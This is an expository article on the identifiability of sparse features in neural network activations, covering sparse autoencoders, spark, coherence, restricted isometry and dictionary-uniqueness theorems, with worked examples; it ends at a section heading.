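# Identifiability of sparse features from neural network activations

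## What it means for activations to determine their features

The identifiability of sparse features is the question of whether a network's activations determine a single set of underlying features, or whether many different sets would explain the same activations equally well. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside trained networks, often speak of "the" features of a model, which assumes that there is only one such set.

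### Activations as sums of directions

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer puts out a list of numbers. That list is an activation: a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, $d$ is 768. A feature is, loosely, some property of the input that the activation carries, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, conceded that a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to come by. They were more definite about how a network stores one. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activation for an input is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of that feature:

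$$x = Az = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots + z_ma_m$$

The matrix $A$ is the dictionary and its $m$ columns are the atoms. The vector $z$ is the code for this input, and its support is the set of atoms with nonzero entries. Sparsity means that at most $k$ entries are nonzero, with $k$ much smaller than $m$. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the example headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its activation would be the sum of an atom for tennis, one for each player, one for championship matches, one for England and a few more. The atoms for cats and algebraic geometry would have zero entries in $z$. The model only requires the step from features to activation to be linear, so whether a text mentions tennis can be a complicated function of its words.

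There are presumably many more than 768 properties worth tracking. A dictionary with more atoms than the activation has coordinates ($m > d$) is overcomplete, and a network that represents more features than it has dimensions holds them in superposition. The atoms then cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature picks up some interference from others. Elhage and colleagues showed in very small networks that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were dense, meaning often active, but stored extra ones along overlapping directions when they were sparse.

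*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example of how sparsity lets activations represent more features than dimensions with few errors. Two on-or-off features share a single dimension, with directions $+1$ and $-1$, so that $x = z_1 - z_2$. A positive $x$ means the first feature is on, and a negative $x$ means the second is. The features can't be read correctly from $x$ only when both are on and cancel to zero. If each is on independently for one input in a hundred, this happens on average for one input in ten thousand.

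### Why reconstruction fixes nothing

In that example somebody had already written down the directions. With a trained network nobody has, and all anyone can collect is a large sample of $x$. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that $d = m = 2$ and that the true atoms are $a_1 = (1,0)$ and $a_2 = (1,1)$. An input with the first feature at strength 3 has code $(3,0)$ and activation $(3,0)$. An input with the second feature at strength 2 has code $(0,2)$ and activation $(2,2)$. Now pick a matrix $M$ that has an inverse, more or less at random:

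$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad M^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad AM=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The new dictionary $AM$ has atoms $(2,1)$ and $(3,2)$. Multiplying the old codes by $M^{-1}$ gives new codes $(6,-3)$ and $(-2,2)$. And these work perfectly: $6\,(2,1) - 3\,(3,2) = (3,0)$, and $-2\,(2,1) + 2\,(3,2) = (2,2)$. Nothing about this $M$ was special, because

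$$x = Az = (AM)(M^{-1}z)$$

for every invertible $M$. In the overcomplete case $M$ is an $m$-by-$m$ matrix and the same line of algebra goes through. So the requirement that a dictionary rebuild the activations, taken alone, leaves infinitely many dictionaries standing.

The coordinates of $x$ don't naturally determine the features either. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying a word embedding (the vector a language model assigns to a word) by an invertible matrix, and the weights after it by the inverse, gives an identical model whose coordinates have entirely different meanings. Coordinates do have a special status where a layer applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, but even there features often fail to line up with them.

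Sparsity narrows the choice of dictionary. If each input contains only one of the two features, every true code has a single nonzero entry, and we can require the same of any alternative code. This rules out $(6,-3)$ and $(-2,2)$, which each have two nonzero entries. $M^{-1}$ must now map every code with one nonzero entry to another such code, so each of its columns must have exactly one nonzero entry. These two entries must be in different rows, because otherwise the matrix would not be invertible. $M$ can therefore only swap the two atoms, rescale them or flip their signs. Geometrically, the activations lie on two lines through the origin, and a dictionary that represents each activation with one atom needs an atom on each line.

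If inputs mixed the two features freely, the activations would fill the plane, and any two atoms pointing in different directions could represent them. The sparsity constraint doesn't rule out any such pair when $k = d$.

Swapping, stretching and flipping atoms are the trivial ambiguities, which no amount of data could remove. They are harmless, since doubling an atom and halving its strength changes nothing, and an atom for "past rather than future" represents the same feature as one for "future rather than past". Conventions can remove some of these ambiguities. Peng and colleagues give every atom length one and allow only nonnegative strengths, which leaves just the order free. Given a class of allowed dictionaries and codes, the pair $(A, z)$ is identifiable within that class if every other allowed pair that produces the same distribution of activations differs from it only by trivial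 ambiguities. A pair that is identifiable within one class may not be identifiable within a looser one, because the looser class can allow substantially different pairs that produce the same distribution.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

The model predates its use on artificial networks. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of unknown components. They searched for components that rebuilt the patches while keeping the weights sparse. The components they found were localized, oriented, edge-like patterns, much like those that drive simple cells in the visual cortex. More relevant here, they also composed artificial images from components they had chosen, some of them overlapping, and their algorithm recovered those components. Olshausen and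 Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, then focused on codes with more elements than the input has dimensions.

After *Toy Models of Superposition*, Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* repeated that kind of check on synthetic activations with known features, and a very simple network recovered them surprisingly well. Two groups then applied sparse autoencoders to real language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) connected the work to the AI safety goal of explaining a model through a complete list of its features, and so guaranteeing that it will not, for instance, deceive. A complete list would be much less useful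 for this purpose if there were several and they disagreed.

The network in question is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It has one hidden layer, wider than the activation it reads, and training adjusts it to reproduce that activation at its output:

$$\hat z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat x = \hat A\hat z + b$$

The matrix $W$ and the offsets $b$ and $c$ are learned along with $\hat A$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the original form, training minimizes the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of $\hat z$, which pushes most of them to zero. The TopK form drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest hidden values for each input. A hidden unit together with its column of $\hat A$ is called a latent, a neutral term chosen because it may or may not be a feature. For example, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward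 Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted 4,096 latents to the 768 coordinates of Pythia-160M with $k = 40$. An SAE computes its code with one matrix multiplication and a cutoff, whereas classical methods search for the best sparse code for each input. Bricken and colleagues preferred the weaker method because it scales to billions of activations and because they worried that a stronger one might find features the model itself cannot access.

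### What identifiability is not

People have offered several kinds of evidence that an SAE has found a model's features, and most of it bears on something else.

Low reconstruction error is the most common evidence offered that activations determine their features. It does not prove this, because both dictionaries in the two-by-two example have an error of exactly zero. It can also fail as a rough guide. Of the four SAE designs that Nelson and colleagues compared on Pythia-160M, the one with the lowest error also had the worst match between separately trained dictionaries.

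Another possible sign that latents are the model's features is that people can interpret them. A common test scores how well a verbal description of a latent predicts when it is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for SAEs on trained language models and on untrained ones, so a high score cannot show that the model learned those features. A clear description also doesn't show that a latent is a single atom. For example, a latent for "French text that mentions a dog" is easy to understand but could combine two features.

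Agreement between runs is a closer definition, but runs can agree on a wrong answer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two properties. A method has statistical identifiability if repeated training gives the same answer, up to simple transformations and perhaps a small tolerance. It has structural identifiability if that answer also matches whatever actually generated the data. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, but not the reverse. On the example above, principal component analysis, which picks out perpendicular directions of greatest variance, would return the same two directions every time, but they could never both be correct because the true atoms are 45 degrees apart. On a real network, only agreement can be measured, because nobody has the true features to compare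 with. A paper that calls an SAE "identifiable" may mean either property. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* uses the word for agreement of both the dictionary and the codes, which it treats as a bare minimum.

Adding a latent's direction to an activation can change what the model writes even if that direction is not one of the true features. In the example, the false atom $(2,1)$ equals $a_1 + a_2$, so pushing along it raises both features together and would change the output substantially. A direction can also be a genuine ingredient of the activations and have no effect on anything downstream. Shi and colleagues therefore put identification and causal use at separate levels on their scale of claims about features, each needing its own evidence.

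### The argument to test

The case for treating a fitted dictionary as a model's features has four premises about recovery:

1. Activations are sparse sums of fixed directions.
2. The directions are well enough separated.
3. Features occur in rich enough combinations.
4. The fitting method reaches the right solution, at the right size and sparsity.

If all four hold, the method recovers the features uniquely, up to trivial ambiguities. One more premise turns this into a claim about the model:

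5. What the method recovers belongs to the network and not only to the data.

The logic of the first part is reasonable. Peng and colleagues prove that when a dictionary is suitably separated and its codes are sufficiently varied, no other dictionary of the same size can represent the same activations equally sparsely. They also note that the theorem can be used in reverse. Separately trained SAEs do not return identical dictionaries, so anyone who accepts the theorem must conclude either that one of its conditions fails or that the fitting is at fault. A reader could reasonably take the strength of the theorem's conclusion as evidence that activations are not built this way.

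Separation matters because an overcomplete dictionary can represent the same activation in more than one way. If we add a third atom $a_3 = (0,1)$ to the example, the activation $(1,1)$ can be either $a_2$ alone or $a_1 + a_3$. Mathematicians measure the risk of this ambiguity with quantities such as the spark, which is the smallest number of linearly dependent atoms, and the coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine between two distinct atoms.

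Rich combinations of features also matter, because if two features always appeared together in fixed proportion, the data would contain only their sum and no method could separate them. Peng and colleagues imagine someone whose window always shows a tree beside a sidewalk. That person could use the single word "sidewalktree" for both until a tree appeared alone.

The premise about fitting can fail while the other three hold. Nelson and colleagues generated artificial data from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, which gave them sparsity, separation and variety by construction. Ordinary TopK SAEs trained on these data still disagreed badly. After the best possible matching, the average cosine similarity between the atoms of two runs was about 0.61, so at least one run of each pair had failed to recover the true directions. This was partly because the true codes had negative entries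 and a TopK SAE allows only positive ones. Allowing both signs, adding a penalty for poorly separated atoms and giving the encoder several steps instead of one raised the similarity to 0.999. On Pythia-160M, the same changes together made agreement slightly worse than TopK's, which suggests that real activations pose some difficulty the artificial ones lack.

We can also get the size or sparsity wrong, because nobody knows the true $m$ or $k$. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives an identifiability result for an unknown number of features, where the target is the smallest set of features that accounts for the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the best possible SAE recovers the true features when they are so sparse that more than one is rarely active at a time. The Wimbledon headline is less sparse than this, with several features active at once.

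The last premise deserves more attention than it gets. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, and they declined to choose. They did find similar features in different models, and took this as a hint that features have some existence beyond any single model. But features may recur across models because they belong to the text that all the models process. Olshausen and Field got a tidy dictionary directly from photographs, without a trained network. Uniqueness can't settle whether features belong to the network or to the data, because it concerns only the distribution of $x$, which depends on both the network and its inputs.

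## Uniqueness of the code when the directions are known

Suppose the true dictionary $A$ is known and only the code $z$ behind each activation $x$ is unknown. If $A$ is overcomplete, $x = Az$ has more unknowns than equations, so an activation that has one code has infinitely many. If $z$ and $z'$ are two different codes for the same activation, then $A(z - z') = 0$, so the entries of $z - z'$ are the coefficients of a combination of atoms that sums to zero. Whether a sparse code is unique depends on the smallest number of atoms that can cancel in this way.

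Nelson and colleagues' experiment on Pythia-160M is a good running example, with $d = 768$ coordinates and $m = 4096$ atoms, at most $k = 40$ of them active.

### Spark

The spark of $A$ is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. If $\mathrm{spark}(A) > 2k$, each activation has at most one code with $k$ or fewer nonzero entries. Suppose two different codes of this kind gave the same activation. Their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries and $A$ would map it to zero, so some set of at most $2k$ atoms would be linearly dependent, which contradicts $\mathrm{spark}(A) > 2k$.

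Conversely, if $\mathrm{spark}(A) \le 2k$, a smallest dependent set has at most $2k$ atoms. Moving half of the terms in its dependence relation to the other side of the equation gives two different codes, each with at most $k$ atoms, for the same activation. So every $k$-sparse code is unique exactly when $\mathrm{spark}(A) > 2k$, a theorem that PlanetMath's *uniqueness of a sparse solution* credits to Donoho and Elad. The atoms $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ from the earlier example have spark 3. Codes with one active atom are therefore unique, but codes with two are not, as the activation $(1,1)$ showed.

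Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, call the result elementary and yet surprising. If a code has fewer nonzero entries than half the spark, no other code of that activation is as sparse, so counting the nonzero entries is enough to confirm that it is the sparsest. In a combinatorial search, one can usually check only that no small change improves a candidate.

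Any 769 vectors in 768 dimensions are dependent, so the spark in the running example cannot exceed 769. Uniqueness is therefore possible in principle up to $k = 384$, far above the 40 that the SAE used. Confirming it directly for $k = 40$ would require checking that every set of 80 atoms is independent, and there are about $10^{170}$ such sets. Nobody knows a general shortcut, and Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that computing the spark is NP-hard.

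Spark is also brittle. A dictionary with random Gaussian entries has maximum spark with probability 1, and so does any other dictionary after a tiny random perturbation of its entries, even if two of its atoms are almost identical. A learned dictionary could therefore easily pass the test while containing pairs of atoms that a very small error in $x$ would confuse. This matters because SAEs never reconstruct real activations exactly.

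### Coherence

Coherence is much easier to compute, because it only involves pairs of atoms:

$$\mu = \max_{i\neq j}\frac{|a_i^\top a_j|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a_j\|}$$

For 4,096 atoms this means about 8.4 million cosines, which a computer gets through quickly. A low coherence guarantees a high spark. To see why, scale the atoms to length one and suppose that $p$ of them cancel, $c_1a_1 + \dots + c_pa_p = 0$, with $c_1$ the largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the inner product with $a_1$ gives

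$$|c_1| = \Big|\sum_{j=2}^{p} c_j\,a_1^\top a_j\Big| \le (p-1)\,\mu\,|c_1|$$

So a cancellation needs at least $1 + 1/\mu$ atoms. Combining this with the spark theorem, a $k$-sparse code is unique whenever

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1\mu\right)$$

How low can coherence go? There is only so much room in $d$ dimensions, and the Welch bound puts a floor under the worst overlap:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{3328}{768\times 4095}} \approx 0.033$$

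Even a perfectly spread dictionary of this size would give $\tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu) \approx 15.9$, so the coherence bound can guarantee uniqueness only up to $k = 15$. Guaranteeing it for $k = 40$ would require a coherence below $1/79$, which is impossible for 4,096 atoms unless the activations have at least 2,474 coordinates.

Codes can be unique even when the coherence certificate fails. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine is typically about 0.19, which certifies uniqueness only up to $k = 3$. Yet the same dictionary has spark 769, so its codes are unique up to $k = 384$. The coherence bound is much lower because it is derived for the worst case, in which every pair of atoms overlaps as much as the most overlapping pair and all the overlaps add up in the same direction.

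Knowing more about the dictionary's structure can tighten the bound. If $A$ consists of two orthonormal bases, such as spikes and sinusoids, Elad and Bruckstein's improved condition is $k < 1/\mu$, which nearly doubles the sparsity level at which uniqueness is guaranteed. *New and Improved Conditions for Uniqueness of Sparsest Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Systems* (2012) lists this condition and a weaker improvement for more than two bases. However, there is no obvious reason to expect a language model's features to form such bases.

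### Restricted isometry

What we would like is a condition that deals with whole sets of atoms, as spark does, and also leaves a margin for error. Candès and Tao's restricted isometry property does both. Let $\delta_s$ be the smallest number for which

$$(1-\delta_s)\|z\|^2 \le \|Az\|^2 \le (1+\delta_s)\|z\|^2$$

holds for every $z$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries. When $\delta_s$ is small, the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every such code.

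If $\delta_{2k} < 1$, the dictionary maps no nonzero difference between two $k$-sparse codes to zero, so the codes are unique. The left-hand inequality also limits how close the activations of different codes can be. With $\delta_{2k} = 0.5$, two codes one unit apart give activations at least 0.7 units apart, so a small error in $x$ can't cause one to be mistaken for the other. Near-duplicate atoms weaken this guarantee because they force $\delta_{2k}$ close to 1. If two atoms have a cosine of 0.999, swapping one for the other gives a squared distance between activations that is only a thousandth of the squared distance between the codes, so $\delta_2$ is at least 0.999.

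Shi and colleagues give the standard result that suitable random matrices have the property once $d$ is of order $k\log(m/k)$. In the running example, $k\log(m/k)$ is about 185, so 768 coordinates are enough if the unstated constant is no more than about four. By contrast, coherence certificates only reach sparsities of order $\sqrt d$.

Restricted isometry is as hard to check as spark. It must hold for every set of 80 atoms, so the direct test has to go through the same $10^{170}$ sets and measure how much each one stretches or shrinks its codes. Testing a sample of them could find a bad set but could not prove that none exists. Coherence gives a quick upper bound, $\delta_{2k} \le (2k-1)\mu$, but in the running example the bound is never below 2.5, and we need it to be below 1. The theorem about random matrices doesn't apply either, because training does not draw atoms at random. Nobody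 can therefore fully check whether a real model satisfies restricted isometry, or the approximate isometry condition in Nelson and colleagues' theory of SAEs, so anyone who relies on either has to assume it.

### Non-negative codes

Good separation cannot rescue codes that are too dense. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$a_1 = (1,0),\quad a_2 = \big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\quad a_3 = \big(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\qquad a_1+a_2+a_3 = 0$$

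Three unit vectors spaced 120° apart in the plane have coherence $\tfrac12$, which is the Welch bound for three atoms in two dimensions, so no arrangement has lower coherence. But if all three features are active at equal strength, the activation is zero, just as it is when none are active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. A solver looking for the sparsest code would return no active features, which is wrong when all three are active.

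This dictionary has spark 3, so the spark theorem guarantees uniqueness only for $k = 1$. If strengths can be negative, codes with two active atoms are not always unique, since $a_1 + a_2 = -a_3$. But a ReLU SAE never produces a negative strength. If the true codes are also non-negative, $-a_3$ is ruled out and codes with two active atoms become unique, because the three pairs of atoms span three wedges that tile the plane. Each activation lies either inside one wedge or on a border, where a single atom suffices.

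Let $w$ be a nonzero vector with $Aw = 0$. Its positive entries form one non-negative code, its negative entries (with the sign flipped) form another, and both give the same activation. Non-negative $k$-sparse codes are therefore unique exactly when every such $w$ has more than $k$ positive entries or more than $k$ negative entries. For the three directions, every such $w$ is a multiple of $(1,1,1)$, so uniqueness fails only at $k = 3$.

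Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky (2008), in *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique*, proved a stronger result under stronger conditions. They gave conditions under which a sparse non-negative code is the only non-negative code, sparse or dense, so a solver can look for any non-negative solution without enforcing sparsity. Their theorem applies to dictionaries whose atoms all lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin, and the sparsity it requires depends on a form of coherence.

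*A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (Wang, Xu and Tang, 2010) shows that this one-sidedness is necessary. Without it, some non-negative combination of atoms cancels to zero, and adding any amount of that combination to a code leaves the activation unchanged. The paper also shows that $k$-sparse codes are unique exactly when every $w$ has more than $k$ positive entries and more than $k$ negative ones. Random Gaussian atoms are almost never one-sided when $d$ is less than half of $m$. In the running example $d/m$ is 0.19, and by the paper's formula the chance that 4,096 random atoms are one-sided is less than one in $10^{370}$. For such a dictionary, non-negativity can help alongside a sparsity limit, but it can't guarantee a unique code without one.

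Requiring the code to be non-negative sometimes does nothing to make it unique. Slawski and Hein (2011) point out that if a dictionary contains the opposite of every atom, non-negative codes can produce everything that signed codes can. An SAE with separate latents for "past" and "future" pointing in opposite directions would have this problem for those two latents, because raising both by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged.

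### Finding the code, and the one-step encoder

Finding the unique code by trying every set of 40 atoms out of 4,096 would take about $3 \times 10^{96}$ attempts, and the general problem is NP-hard. Two practical methods avoid this exhaustive search when the code is sparse enough. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one atom at a time, choosing the one that best matches what remains of the activation and then refitting the strengths of all the chosen atoms. Basis pursuit minimizes the sum of the entries' absolute values instead of the number of nonzero entries, which is a convex problem that standard software can solve. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that both methods find the sparsest code whenever $k < \tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$. Basis pursuit is also guaranteed to find it at much larger $k$ if the dictionary's restricted isometry constant is small enough.

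An SAE encoder does neither of these things, because it only multiplies once and applies a cutoff. In the example with three directions, if the first feature has strength 1 and the second has strength 0.3, the activation's inner products with the atoms are $0.85$, $-0.2$ and $-0.65$. An encoder that used the atoms as its directions would return $(0.85, 0, 0)$ and miss the second feature, because interference from the first makes the second inner product negative. Matching pursuit restricted to non-negative strengths also starts with $a_1$, but after it subtracts that atom's contribution, only $a_2$ has a positive inner product with the remainder. The refit then gives $(1, 0.3, 0)$ exactly.

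*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that no choice of weights lets a one-step encoder recover every code when $m > d$ and $k \ge 2$, even where restricted isometry makes the code recoverable. A slightly simplified version of the argument starts from an encoder that recovers every code. Before the cutoff, it computes $Gz + c$, where $G = WA$ and $c$ collects the offsets. Whenever feature $i$ is active, entry $i$ must equal $z_i$. If feature $j$ gets stronger while feature $i$ stays fixed, entry $i$ must not change, so $G_{ij} = 0$. If feature $i$ gets stronger, entry $i$ must rise by the same amount, so $G_{ii} = 1$. $G$ is therefore the $m$-by-$m$ identity matrix, which has rank $m$. But $G$ passes through only $d$ coordinates, so its rank is at most $d$, and no such encoder exists. The same argument covers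 TopK, which also leaves the values it keeps unchanged.

The amortisation gap is how far the encoder's codes fall short of the best available sparse codes. "Amortised" means that the SAE learns one function for all inputs, which spreads the computation used in training over them. The gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains.

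The theorem covers the worst case. It requires exact recovery of every allowed code and assumes that every pair of features can be active together at freely varying strengths. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier work showing that one-step encoders recover most codes with high probability when the codes are random and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. The argument also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or repeated refinement. The size of the gap in practice therefore has to be measured.

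To measure it, O'Neill and colleagues generated activations with $d = 8$, $m = 16$ and $k = 3$, gave each method the true dictionary and compared the inferred codes with the true ones. An encoder with one extra hidden layer reached a correlation nearly 10% higher than the SAE's. Starting from the SAE's codes and optimising them separately for each input did best, but even the best correlations were only about 0.75. A unique code is possible at these sizes, since $2k = 6$ is below the maximum spark of 9, but coherence-based guarantees cover at most $k = 2$, so the optimiser was not guaranteed to find it. In a larger test with $d = 200$, $m = 1000$ and $k = 20$, where the encoders trained directly on the true codes, the SAE fell slightly further behind.

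O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether stronger encoders produce features that are hard to interpret, a concern close to Bricken and colleagues' worry about inaccessible features. They trained three methods on GPT-2 activations, had a language model describe the features, and scored the descriptions by how well they predicted the features' activity. The encoder with a hidden layer had a median score of 0.83, against about 0.6 for both the SAE and an iterative sparse-coding method, so stronger encoders can evidently produce interpretable features. But the iterative method, the closest of the three to an exact solver, did no better than the SAE, which O'Neill and colleagues attributed to poor tuning. It is also possible that GPT-2 doesn't use a feature that people can describe.

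## Uniqueness of the dictionary when only activations are seen

In a trained network the dictionary $A$ is also unknown, so the activations have to determine both the dictionary and the codes. Several theorems show that they can if the atoms are separated enough and the codes vary enough. Each theorem rules out other dictionaries that represent the same activations just as sparsely. The theorems differ in which dictionaries they rule out and in how much data they need.

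### Atoms as the lines where subspaces meet

All codes with the same support of $k$ atoms give activations in the $k$-dimensional subspace that those atoms span. Sparse data therefore lie on a union of $k$-dimensional subspaces, one for each support that occurs. An atom lies in every subspace whose support includes it, so we can look for atoms where the subspaces meet.

Take five atoms in four dimensions, with $k = 2$:

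$$a_1=(1,0,0,0),\; a_2=(0,1,0,0),\; a_3=(0,0,1,0),\; a_4=(0,0,0,1),\; a_5=(1,1,1,1)$$

There are ten pairs of atoms, so the data lie on ten planes through the origin. Any four of the atoms are linearly independent, so the spark is 5, just above $2k = 4$. The plane of $a_1$ and $a_2$ contains the points $(s,t,0,0)$, and the plane of $a_1$ and $a_5$ contains the points $(u+v,u,u,u)$. A point on both must have $u = 0$, so these planes meet along the line through $a_1$. The plane of $a_3$ and $a_5$ contains the points $(u,u,u+v,u)$ and meets the plane of $a_1$ and $a_2$ only at the origin.

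Of the 45 pairs of planes, 30 share an atom and intersect in the line it spans, while the other 15 share no atom and meet only at the origin. The 30 intersections give only five distinct lines, each contained in four planes. Each line determines one atom up to scale and sign, so anyone who knew the ten planes could recover the dictionary.

We need at least three activations on each plane to identify it, because any two activations span a plane, whether or not it is one of the ten. If the strengths are random, a third activation falls in that plane only if all three came from the same pair of atoms. Three activations from each pair, 30 in total, are enough to rule out any rival with five atoms. Such a rival also has ten planes, and each can contain at most three of the activations. To cover all 30, each must contain exactly three. Those three must come from one true pair, so every rival plane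 is a true plane. Since the planes are the same, they meet in the same lines, so the rival is $A$ again.

This counting argument depends on how many atoms the rival dictionary has. A dictionary with six atoms has fifteen planes, which could hold 30 activations at two per plane, so counting alone no longer rules it out.

With fewer dimensions, some meeting lines are not atoms. *Robust overcomplete matrix recovery for sparse sources using a generalized Hough transform* (Theis, Georgiev and Cichocki, 2004) uses four atoms in three dimensions, which gives six planes, one for each pair of atoms. Any two planes through the origin in three dimensions meet in a line, so the three pairs of planes that share no atom create three false candidates. Atoms can still be recognised because three planes pass through each one, while only two pass through a false candidate. From 1,000 samples, the paper's algorithm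 found the six planes and then the four atoms almost exactly, even with 80% of the samples replaced by random outliers. For each sample, the algorithm adds a count to every plane that could contain it, on a grid whose size grows exponentially with $d$, so it would be impractical in 768 dimensions.

### Theorems for nearly dense codes

*Sparse component analysis and blind source separation of underdetermined mixtures* (Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki, 2005) gives conditions that cover such cases. Every $d$ atoms must be linearly independent, and each code may have up to $d-1$ nonzero entries. The hyperplane spanned by each choice of $d-1$ atoms must also contain at least $d$ activations, any $d-1$ of them independent. If no activation counts towards two hyperplanes, this requires at least $d\binom{m}{d-1}$ activations, which is 18 for four atoms in three dimensions. Under these conditions, no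 other dictionary of the same size fits the activations with codes this sparse, up to trivial ambiguities. With up to $d-1$ atoms active, the codes are unique only for almost all activations.

The 2005 conditions require too few activations per hyperplane. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, found a counterexample with $m = d = 3$ and $k = 2$. Projected onto a plane, the three atoms become the corners of a triangle, and the activations lie on the lines through its sides. A second triangle can be drawn so that its three side lines cross all three side lines of the first, with nine activations placed at the nine crossings. Each side line of either triangle then holds three activations, as the 2005 conditions require, so both triangles are valid dictionaries. The gap widens with dimension. For four atoms in four dimensions, Cohen and Gillis construct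 data with two valid dictionaries and eight activations on every hyperplane, although the 2005 conditions require only four. Random strengths would produce such arrangements with probability zero, so the error matters only for guarantees that hold in every case.

Cohen and Gillis replaced the count with a correct one for $m = d$. The dictionary and codes are unique among rivals of the same size and sparsity if each hyperplane spanned by $m-1$ atoms contains at least

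$$\left\lfloor\frac{m(m-2)}{m-k}\right\rfloor+1$$

activations, any $m-1$ of them independent. Suppose a rival lacked one of these hyperplanes. Each of its own $m$ hyperplanes could then hold at most $m-2$ of the activations, since $m-1$ of them would already span the missing one. Every activation also has at least $m-k$ zeros in its rival code, so it lies on at least $m-k$ rival hyperplanes. The rival therefore has room for at most $m(m-2)/(m-k)$ of the activations.

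In the three-dimensional case this means four activations on each plane. A refined version of the theorem needs only four on one plane, three on a second that are not on the first, and two on the third that are not on either of the others. Nine activations are therefore enough if they are split this way, but they can fail if each plane has three. If the codes are non-negative, three activations on each plane are enough in three dimensions, because the data must lie on the triangle's sides, not just on the lines extending them, and a straight line meets a triangle's boundary in at most two points unless it contains a side. Cohen and Gillis left higher dimensions open.

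Their theorem avoids the enormous number of supports, but it suits codes with few zeros. With $m = d = 768$ and a tenth of each code's entries zero, it requires 7,641 activations per hyperplane, or about 76,000 in total, because each activation counts towards 77 hyperplanes. With $k = 40$ nonzero entries per code, its requirements contradict each other. It requires 809 activations on each hyperplane, any 767 of which must be linearly independent. If an atom were absent from 767 of them, those 767 would lie in a 766-dimensional space and could not be independent. Each of the hyperplane's 767 atoms must therefore be active in at least 43 of the 809 activations. That requires at least 32,981 nonzero entries, but 809 codes with 40 each have only 32,360, and adding more activations increases the shortfall.

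### Theorems for very sparse codes

The case closest to SAEs has many more atoms than dimensions and few of them active. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved uniqueness there under these conditions:

- The spark of $A$ exceeds $2k$, and every code has exactly $k$ nonzero entries.
- Each of the $\binom{m}{k}$ possible supports occurs in at least $k+1$ codes, and any $k+1$ codes with the same support span $k$ dimensions.
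- Any $k+1$ codes that do not all have the same support span $k+1$ dimensions.

The rival dictionary must be the same size and satisfy the same conditions, including the one on spark. Cohen and Gillis object that the last condition, which rules out accidental subspaces, practically assumes uniqueness. An SAE's dictionary also may not meet the restrictions on the rival, because training doesn't guarantee high spark.

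Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed the extra restrictions. They allow any rival dictionary with $m$ atoms and codes with at most $k$ nonzero entries. If $\mathrm{spark}(A) > 2k$ and each support has $k\binom{m}{k}$ codes, any $k$ of them independent, then every such rival matches $A$ up to trivial ambiguities. The rival has only $\binom{m}{k}$ supports, so by the pigeonhole principle at least $k$ of the activations from each true subspace share a rival support. Those $k$ activations span the true subspace, so the rival's $k$ atoms must span it as well. Once the subspaces agree, intersecting two whose supports differ in one atom gives a subspace of dimension $k-1$, and repeating this gives the lines spanned by individual atoms.

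These same $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ codes work for every dictionary with high enough spark. For one fixed dictionary, Hillar and Sommer used the counting argument given above for five atoms to prove that $k+1$ codes per support are enough with probability one if the strengths are random. If the supports are random too, a failure probability of at most $\beta$ requires about $\frac{k+1}{\beta}\binom{m}{k}$ codes, because every support must still receive at least $k+1$ of them.

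### What counts as rich supports

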